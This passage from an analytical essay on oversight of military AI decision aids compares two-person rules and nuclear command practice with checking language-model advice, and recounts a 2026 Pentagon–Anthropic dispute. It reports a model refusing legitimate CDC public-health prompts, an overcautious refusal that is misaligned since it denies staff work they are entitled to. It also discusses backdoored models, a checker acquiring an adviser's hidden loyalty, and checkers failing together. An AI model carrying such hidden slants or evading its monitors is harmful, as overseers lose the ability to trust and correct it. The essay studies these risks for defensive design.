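Brendan Rittenhouse Green, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks a veto would do little good, because in peacetime the armed forces would probably resist a sudden, unexplained order anyway, and in a war legal limits would not stop a determined president. He also thinks it would do harm, because the United States might need to destroy North Korean missiles that were about to fire, and adversaries might take more risks in a crisis if they thought Washington had become slower to act.

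Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, considers the related worry that an enemy could disable the system by killing one of the people whose consent it needs. He suggests that authority could return to one person under conditions set in advance, which would remove much of an enemy's reason to try. He also asks why anyone who relies on the military to refuse a terrible order would object to making that veto formal. An informal veto leaves everyone unsure who may use it and gives soldiers power over a decision that is supposed to belong to civilians.

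Green's argument is strongest when missiles are already on their way, and the last two proposals in the table make an exception for that case. But Knight-Boyle notes that officials might disagree about whether an enemy attack was under way, and resolving the disagreement could use up the time the exception was meant to save. She also objects to giving unelected officials what amounts to a veto over an elected president.

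A second authoriser would also need a separate basis for judgement. In 1979 a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, and a second official looking at those screens would have seen the same attack. Wellerstein also warns that small groups are prone to groupthink.

A headquarters that uses a decision aid could easily copy the wrong part of the nuclear procedure, in which two people confirm that an order is genuine. Two officers could have done this for the commander's order to fire warning shots even though the model's summary had left out the report about the fishing boat. To catch the omission, the second person has to check the advice before the commander decides. At that stage, American nuclear procedure requires only the President's consent.

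### Two people who fail together

The rule depends on the two people not failing for the same reason. Robbers defeated it at the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, where only two officials together could open the vault. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) describes how the robbers took over both men's homes, held their families and told the men to go to work as usual the next day. After closing time the two officials let the robbers in, and the robbers left with £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials as an accomplice, but a court acquitted him.

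In 1983, two guards at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow each knew part of the vault's combination. An employee had told robbers which two. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and left with three tons of gold. The control worked as its designers intended, since no one person could open the vault, but it did not stop the robbers from threatening both guards.

The second person can also be part of the plot. After death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, officials posted extra security staff at her home. Bunn and Sagan write that a long-serving bodyguard and a newly added one conspired to kill her.

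Scott Sagan drew a general warning from such cases in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks had led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. He argued that adding guards can reduce security in three ways. First, the guards may share a weakness, or a new guard may be a traitor. Second, each guard may slacken because someone else is also watching. Third, managers who feel safer may take more risks.

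Matthew Bunn accepted that guards affect one another but questioned the size of the effect. His reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), points out that Sagan's figures for slackness were assumptions. Sagan supposed that one guard working alone stops an attack 75% of the time, and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn changed this to a proportional loss of 15% or 5%. If *e* is the effectiveness of each of *n* guards, the group stops an attack with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, which gives these results:

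| Guards | Each new guard costs the others 15 points | Each costs the others 15% | Each costs the others 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps and the harm begins with the third, so his argument about slackness is a much better objection to large teams than to pairs. It also matters less for a missile crew, because no launch can happen if one officer leaves the work to the other. But someone who only has to read and sign a document can slack off unnoticed.

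Bunn added that a larger force can make a two-person rule possible, and that one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. He wanted evidence from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot supply the missing measurements.

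### What shared failures do to the numbers

Suppose two checkers review a model's advice, and each misses 5% of the bad advice. Let *s* be the share of those misses that are common to both, because the checkers had the same training, read the same misleading summary or had the same backdoor. The remaining misses are independent. The probability that both miss a piece of bad advice is then about

0.05*s* + (0.05(1 − *s*))².

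The first term covers shared misses, and the second covers cases in which both happen to fail separately. The first term soon dominates as the proportion of shared misses rises. If only one miss in 20 is shared, the joint miss rate almost doubles, from 0.25% to 0.48%.

The second checker also rejects some sound advice. Suppose each checker rejects 4% of it, the same share *s* of those rejections is common to both, and the commander sees only advice that both approve.

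| Share of errors in common | Bad advice that both miss | Sound advice that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.0% |

In the last row, the second checker is a copy of the first, so adding it doesn't block any more sound advice or catch any more bad advice. It still makes the procedure look safer.

Two checkers might miss many of the same bad answers but raise false alarms independently. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 of them bad, a single checker would let through five bad answers and hold back 396 sound ones. Adding a second checker that shares 60% of the first's misses but raises false alarms independently would stop about two more bad answers and hold back another 380 sound ones. That may be worthwhile if a bad answer could start a war and the staff have time to look again at the rejected ones. It is not worthwhile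 for routine supply questions.

Checking also takes time. If each check takes 15 minutes and one follows the other, the commander waits half an hour. If the checkers work at the same time, the commander still has to wait for the slower one. If each checker has an independent 10% chance of missing a deadline, the pair will miss it 19% of the time.

### Two people for every change

The closest match to the nuclear rule is a requirement that two people approve any change to a model's weights, training data or standing instructions. One person should not be able to make such a change alone, as a case at xAI showed in May 2025. Someone at the company changed the instructions for Grok in the middle of the night, and for several hours the chatbot brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised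 new checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without review.

Published laboratory standards emphasise theft more than tampering. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that two people would have to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models, and that the company would limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), defines five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. It recommends that developers reduce the number of people with access to the weights and set up programmes against insider threats. These measures also make tampering harder, but someone with permission to train a model could tamper with it without stealing it.

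The first version of SLSA, a standard for ordinary software that Google proposed in 2021, reserved its top level for software in which two people had reviewed every change. Cloud companies already sell systems that block a sensitive operation until a set number of people have approved it.

How well this works depends on whether the second person can understand the change. Standing instructions may run to a few pages, and a competent reviewer can read them all and ask why any sentence is there. Training data is harder to review, because there may be far too much of it to read and the harmful part may look harmless. When Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer one user in German, the poisoned examples were only lists of numbers. Two careful reviewers would both have passed them, so for such data *s* is close to 1.

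Nobody can tell what a change to a model's weights does by reading them. Two people can confirm that the new weights came from the approved training run, were trained on the approved data and passed their tests, but they cannot confirm that the weights are free of backdoors. The Air Force's standard requires each person to be able to detect a wrong procedure, so the two-person rule can cover the process of changing the model but not the resulting weights.

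The rule can delay an urgent repair, because one of the two approvers may be asleep or dead. One remedy, based on the Minuteman voting system, is to authorise five people and accept approval from any two. They should work in different places and not all report to the same manager, since a manager who can order two subordinates to sign can in effect approve a repair alone.

### A person checking a model

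In the second arrangement a model writes the advice and an officer checks it. People and models fail in different ways, so *s* ought to be low. But the officer usually reads the advice before forming a judgement, so the advice may influence that judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied this influence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile. After giving an answer, some received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change it. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

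The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results don't predict how often a trained officer would defer to a model. But they suggest that a short introductory course could leave staff at the worst point on the curve, where they know enough to trust a model but not enough to doubt it.

Experiments with language models suggest the same thing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and the option of consulting a model's advice. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the doctors who were offered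 advice without these errors. This was a small trial, and a model that is wrong in half its cases is unusually bad. A model that is nearly always right might be harder to check, because its users would have less practice at catching its errors.

Asking the model to explain itself is an unreliable remedy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A backdoored model could give a fluent and consistent explanation, so sources are more useful to a headquarters than contradictions are, if someone opens the sources.

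A missile crew avoids part of this problem because both officers look at the message and the authenticator themselves. An officer who reads only the model's summary is more like a crew member who takes a partner's word that the codes match. To be an independent check, the officer has to read the reports themselves. If a summary of 40 reports leaves out one that matters, an officer who reads five of them at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. Reading 20 raises the chance to 50%, but then the model has saved only half the reading.

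An easier method is to have the officer write down a provisional judgement based on the most important reports before seeing the model's, so that there is a record of any disagreement. The officer may still give way, as some of Horowitz and Kahn's participants did after answering first, but someone else can see the change and ask why.

### One model checking another

A second model is an attractive checker because it can read all 40 reports in a minute and never gets tired, but it is doubtful that its errors would be independent of the first model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a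 third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

That 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not show how often that happens, so it is not the *s* of the formula. It is still evidence against assuming that *s* is close to zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If an armed force replaces both its adviser and its checker with better models, each may therefore improve while the checker adds less.

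Related models can also share traits that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models. The researchers explain this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's output tends to move all of its behaviour closer to the other's, whatever the output is about.

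A developer might well build a small, cheap checker by training it on a large adviser's answers. If both models started from the same weights and the adviser had a secret loyalty, the checker could acquire that loyalty even from answers that look innocent. It would then approve the slanted advice it was meant to catch. Using a checker that started from different weights removes most of this danger, but both models could still have trained on the same poisoned data.

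Adding a person after the second model may help less than it seems to. An officer who sees that the second model has already approved the advice has a reason to read it less carefully, which is Sagan's second mechanism. The officer could instead review a random sample of answers without being told what the second model decided.

An armed force can measure the overlap in the errors two checkers miss, much as Bunn wanted to test guards. It could insert 2,000 known errors into otherwise sound advice and give that advice to both checkers. A checker with a 5% miss rate would overlook about 100 of the errors. The other would overlook about five of those 100 if the two fail independently, but about 61 at *s* = 0.6. Even a much smaller test would reveal a difference that large.

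The test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to insert, so it would probably miss a backdoor, as other tests do. An enemy with copies of both models could also search for messages that fool both at once, and the average overlap would then be a poor guide to how the pair would perform against that enemy.

For some errors, the best second checker is a short conventional program rather than another language model. The program could compare a summary with the list of 40 reports and name every report that the summary does not cite. Because it does not process the text of the reports, it cannot misread them or be affected by a trigger in them. It would have flagged the missing report about the fishing boat, but it would also flag every report that the model had good reason to leave out, and an officer would have to look at each one.

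## Who may change or withhold a military model

Requiring two people to approve every change protects a model from a lone rogue employee, but it does not settle which organization's employees should be able to change it. The United States faced a similar question about its first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces objected that they could lose vital hours collecting the bombs in an emergency, and that crews could not become familiar with weapons kept by someone else. In 1948 President Truman refused to transfer the bombs to the military because he did not regard them as ordinary military weapons.

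The readiness argument became more persuasive as war seemed more likely. Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and President Eisenhower transferred most of the stockpile. Sealed-pit weapons also made it impractical for civilians to keep the nuclear cores separately. By the end of the 1960s the armed forces held nearly all finished weapons. They still depend on a civilian agency to supply their warheads, but that agency answers to the same President.

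In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who could set limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude, which was already on the department's systems. Anthropic was a supplier and did not answer to the President.

### "Any lawful use"

The Department of Defense started using Claude in 2024, before it took the name Department of War. Judge Rita Lin recounted the history in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an example of lethal autonomous warfare is a model that identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches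 the strike. Neither restriction appears to stop a headquarters from using Claude as a decision aid.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

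Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Amodei made a "never" argument about autonomous warfare when he told officials that Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

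Tests could in principle settle the claim about reliability, but not the question of what surveillance law should allow. Besides citing reliability, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

The Pentagon's first argument was about who has authority over the military. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Elected leaders and the law already limit what the armed forces may do, and on this view a supplier that adds its own limits takes over a decision that belongs to the public. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, added an "always" argument that a vendor of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government.

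Both sides could appeal to something like the civilian control in Feaver's trilemma, but Feaver meant control by elected leaders. Nobody elected Anthropic, so its claim to decide how the armed forces use a weapon is weaker than the Atomic Energy Commission's was. A company can still refuse to sell a product for a purpose it thinks unsafe. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable".

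### The fear of a hostile supplier

The designations rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. The model might also "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

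Michael gave several reasons for doubting Anthropic. It had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and he accused it of using the negotiations for public relations and growing hostile in the press. Lin concluded that the memo relied mainly on this public conduct. Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said its leaders had stated in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Finally, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the appeal, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

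The complaint about the phone call is the most serious. The call would have worked like a permissive action link whose code only the supplier held, so a unit that had lost its communications could not have used the exception, however urgent the need. The executive's question is weaker evidence. Judge Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company did not object to it.

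### What Anthropic can do to a model in service

The technical evidence came mostly from two Anthropic executives, and the government did not dispute it. Anthropic delivers a model to the department or one of its main contractors and then has no further part in deploying it. The delivered model is static, so it cannot drift or get worse on its own. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, nor can it access, alter or shut down the model. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model and offer it as a complete replacement.

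The department and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with set baselines. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see whether the department was complying. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block an answer and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

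If Anthropic had cancelled its contracts during a battle, the copies of its model on military computers would presumably have kept working, though the department might have faced a lawsuit afterwards.

By the final hearing, the government had stopped defending the claim about interference during operations. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version before delivery. Lin replied that the department decides when to install a new version, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault.

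That second finding is narrow, because Lin did not have to decide whether tests can catch a well-hidden trigger. Experiments such as *Sleeper Agents* suggest that they often cannot. The government could have cited this research, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason to single out Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

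The company's openness could either support that distrust or weaken it. A supplier with strong views on how an army should use its model has a motive to interfere, but one that planned to sabotage the model would have good reason to sign whatever the army asked for and keep quiet.

### Refusals at the CDC

The government also pointed to a real failure. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model.

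This was a small failure of "always". The model failed impotent by refusing people with a legitimate job to do, though the same refusals might be sensible for an anonymous member of the public. Nobody had planted anything in the model, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence. But the staff would still have lacked the answers if they had needed them during an outbreak.

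The CDC's problem also differed from the dispute over red lines. A contract term relies on the customer to obey it and does not change the model's answers, whereas a restriction built into the product takes effect whether or not the customer has agreed to it. The customer can read the contract's terms but may discover a built-in refusal only when the model refuses a request.

Ordinary testing is good at finding refusals of this kind. If a model refuses one legitimate question in 200, a trial with 1,000 of the agency's own questions has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one refusal.

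### Two laws and two rulings

The two designations went to different courts because they were made under different laws. Lin set one aside on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first passed for the Pentagon in the defence act for 2011 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 for federal agencies |
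| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is about hostile, covert acts | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin read the older law as a defence against hidden attacks, such as malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms.

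She also thought the government's conduct did not fit its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before calling it a threat. These positions are easier to reconcile than she allowed, because depending on a supplier makes it more dangerous to the buyer. Her other examples are stronger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with advanced hacking abilities.

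When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, the law firm Jones Walker reported. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable such models are. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

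Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas found that its restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or kill switch, but the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the department could not be expected to use models "trapped in amber".

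Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

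The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "an adversary". Henderson's objection is still serious, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If each refusal can count as manipulating a product to deny its function, the definition covers almost the whole industry. The Secretary must also find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But the court accepted a "clean break" instead of a slower inquiry into each use of Claude, which makes that condition easier to meet.

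Different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, in breach of the First Amendment, while Katsas found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Lin's case also covered the angry public orders of 27 February, including Hegseth's remark about "a master class in arrogance", but both courts were considering much the same dispute. The courts agreed more about the technology, and neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to switch off a model in service.

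On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

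### A switch, a restriction and the next version

Both the memo and the rulings are easier to assess if one separates three kinds of influence that a supplier might have.

| Kind of influence | Did Anthropic have it? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A remote switch that stops or alters a model in service | No, on the undisputed evidence | The armed force runs its own copy and holds the keys |
| A declared restriction on use | Yes, in the contract | Exceptions agreed in advance, and another way to do the work |
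| Training the next version | Yes, though nobody showed that it had misused this | Keeping the old version, comparing the two and inspecting the new one |

An armed force can rule out a remote switch by running the model on its own computers, with no connection to the supplier. It must also control the key server, or the supplier could keep a headquarters from restarting its model, which is close to what Michael feared.

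The department used Claude through partners' platforms, and a company that runs such a platform might be able to stop the service or rewrite the model's standing instructions even if Anthropic could not. Inspectors who examined only Anthropic would miss this. Like holding keys locally, cutting the connection also makes a faulty model harder to withdraw.

A headquarters can prepare for a declared restriction by listing the tasks that the contract rules out and assigning them to trained staff or another model. It could also negotiate written exceptions in advance.

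Suppose a supplier forbids its model to fire a ship's guns but agrees to an exception when more missiles are approaching than the crew can handle. If the contract defines that number, the captain can apply the exception without calling anyone. As with predelegation, the condition may fit the real attack badly, or a captain may interpret it too broadly. Requiring the captain to call the supplier first would reduce the risk of misuse, but a failed satellite link might then prevent the guns from firing.

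**Training the next version** is the hardest influence to control, because the customer wants the supplier to change the model so that it knows more and makes fewer mistakes. The same training can also make the model more cautious about force, more willing to recommend force, or less willing to discuss certain weapons. The developer may not intend these changes or even notice them.

Testers can look for a shift by giving both versions the same realistic situations. Suppose the old version recommends warning shots in 30% of them and the new one in 40%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, testers would need about 350 independent situations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate rose only from 30% to 31%, they would need about 33,000. If they found a difference, they would still have to decide whether the new version was slanted or had better judgement. This comparison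 would probably miss a backdoor that changed only the answers to one rare phrase.

Testers could find more if they had the model's weights and training records as well as its answers. The department might also buy the right to retrain the model. It published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in the department's strategy. Retraining would free the department from the supplier's choices only if it had people who could do it well. Those people could also tamper with the model, so they would need the same two-person checks as the developer's staff.

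An armed force can also change model versions less often. If each new version has an independent 0.1% chance of carrying a planted fault, adopting 12 versions over four years brings a total risk of about 1.2%. Adopting only every third version reduces this to about 0.4%. But the staff would spend longer with an older model that gave worse advice, and an enemy would have longer to study its weaknesses. A military can't keep one version forever, as the D.C. Circuit said, but it can keep a tested version long enough to avoid accepting a new one in a hurry. It should also store the old weights where it can reload them without the supplier's help.

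### Excluding the supplier

Hegseth's designation removed all three kinds of influence, but only for one company. A replacement supplier will also train the next version of its model, and a promise to allow any lawful use does not prevent a hidden change. Lin quotes a court filing in which the government nearly conceded this, saying that the risk of secret alteration existed "regardless of" the department's contractual rights.

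Exclusion can also harm readiness. After the President's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the civilian agency that now builds American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's model. The department gave itself up to 180 days to find substitutes, which is far better than losing a model during a battle. Still, its staff had to give up a tool that Hegseth himself said had "exquisite capabilities".

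The ruling may also change how much other suppliers disclose. CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. A company that states its limits openly now risks exclusion from defence work. Another company might train similar limits into its model without disclosing them, and the armed force might first learn of them when the model refused a question in wartime.

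## Shifting the balance in peace, crisis and war

A supplier's contract sets the limits on a model in advance, but the right amount of control may change once war is near. Nuclear-armed states control their weapons more tightly at some times than at others, and their plans largely determine when they will loosen control.

### When the ability to fire passes down

Arceneaux sorts command systems by when political leaders give lower commanders the physical ability to use nuclear weapons, whether or not those commanders also have the legal authority.

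| System | When the ability passes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | The United States in the Cold War |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Pakistan |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis or war | China |

The examples come from Narang's 2019 account of these forces, and some details may have changed since. For much of the early Cold War, American bombers on airborne alert carried weapons that their crews could physically deliver. A state can give crews this ability if it trusts them and its procedures. It might also do so because it fears losing its communications in the first attack. Narang thinks Pakistan may briefly have been in that position after its 1998 nuclear tests.

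Pakistan now seems to keep its nuclear weapons disassembled and under central control in peacetime. It built its short-range Nasr missiles to stop an invading Indian army, and they would be useless if India cut the links to the capital before an order went out. Narang expects Pakistan to assemble them and send them into the field once India mobilises. Each brigadier with a Nasr battery would have little experience of handling nuclear weapons, and might then have to judge alone whether the state was in danger.

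China waits much longer before readying its nuclear weapons. It has kept warheads apart from its land-based missiles, and the chair of the Central Military Commission apparently has to approve every step towards higher alert. Its missile units practise fitting the warheads in the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack on China. This arrangement keeps the risk of an unauthorised launch low, but it relies on communications that nobody can fully test before a war.

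### Eisenhower's advance orders

The United States went further and gave some commanders the authority as well as the ability. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the President or a successor. Without this authority, a surprise attack that killed the President or cut him off could have left the forces with no legal order to fire. Feaver and Geers recount that Eisenhower accepted predelegation reluctantly and wrote parts of the instructions himself. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

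Predelegation costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack. It also keeps the chain of command legal and lets the President take back control once communications are restored. The main objection is that a commander who can give a valid order without the President can also make an unauthorised order look valid. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which would have meant starting a nuclear war on one general's reading of the intelligence.

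Orders written in advance can also be wrong for the war that actually occurs. By 1968 one set of instructions provided, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing. An officer who followed them might have destroyed a country that had taken no part in the attack. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders respond to one country without attacking the other, and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

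The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these authorities in 1976. Whether any remain is not public.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union kept tighter central control, so it had more to fear from a strike on Moscow. Its answer was Perimeter, a system that went on duty in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described it to Western researchers, and by the usual account it worked in five steps:

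1. The leadership switched the system on in a crisis. Otherwise it lay dormant.
2. Sensors looked for the light, ground shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers acted, special rockets flew across the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

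Perimeter is often called "Dead Hand", though that name better suits a fully automatic version that Soviet planners considered and, by most accounts, rejected. The system removed most of what an enemy could gain by killing the leaders, but it left the decision to a few relatively junior officers who could ask nobody for advice. Accounts differ on how much choice these officers had. Perimeter may also have helped on the "never" side, because a leader with a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait rather than launch before any missiles arrived.

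In 2019 two American writers proposed an automated command system for the United States. O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the system's information would be least trustworthy when it mattered most, because an adversary would feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and the fighting would then destroy sensors and communications. He concluded that AI should serve as a decision aid and never make the decisions. But a decision aid would receive the same false and incomplete data, so his objection also counts against relying heavily on its advice.

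### Restrictions and workarounds

A government that tightens control may get less of it than it expects, as happened with the Minuteman code of eight zeros. Feaver attributed this paradox of control to subordinates' incentives. The more a headquarters restricts them, even to the point where they can't do their jobs, the more reason they have to get round the restriction, and their superiors may not know they have done so.

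With AI, the usual workaround is an unapproved tool, which security specialists call "shadow AI". An expert quoted by ITPro recalled reports that Pentagon staff used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for days after its launch before anyone blocked it. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #493* (2026) cites a Verizon report that 67% of users in companies used outside AI tools on work devices. According to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency warned in June 2026 that such tools could leak data. Congress has ordered an assessment of the risks.

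In a better-known case, the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency used ChatGPT for work in 2025 although his agency blocked it for others. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reports the agency's statement that he had a temporary exception. The case is less relevant than it looks because his superiors could have known about it, which makes it closer to an official waiver than to a hidden workaround.

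These cases show that people use unapproved tools, but not that tight restrictions drove them to it. Some staff may have preferred the unapproved tool. There is better evidence that an approved tool helps. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform spread quickly after officials made the rules clear, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, and NOTUS reports that more than 1.7 million people have used it. But in July 2026 the US Army brought back limits on AI use because troops had used up their allowances faster than expected (Hale, 2026, *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*). A planner who reaches such a limit during a crisis has a strong reason to open another chatbot.

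### The Pentagon's case for speed

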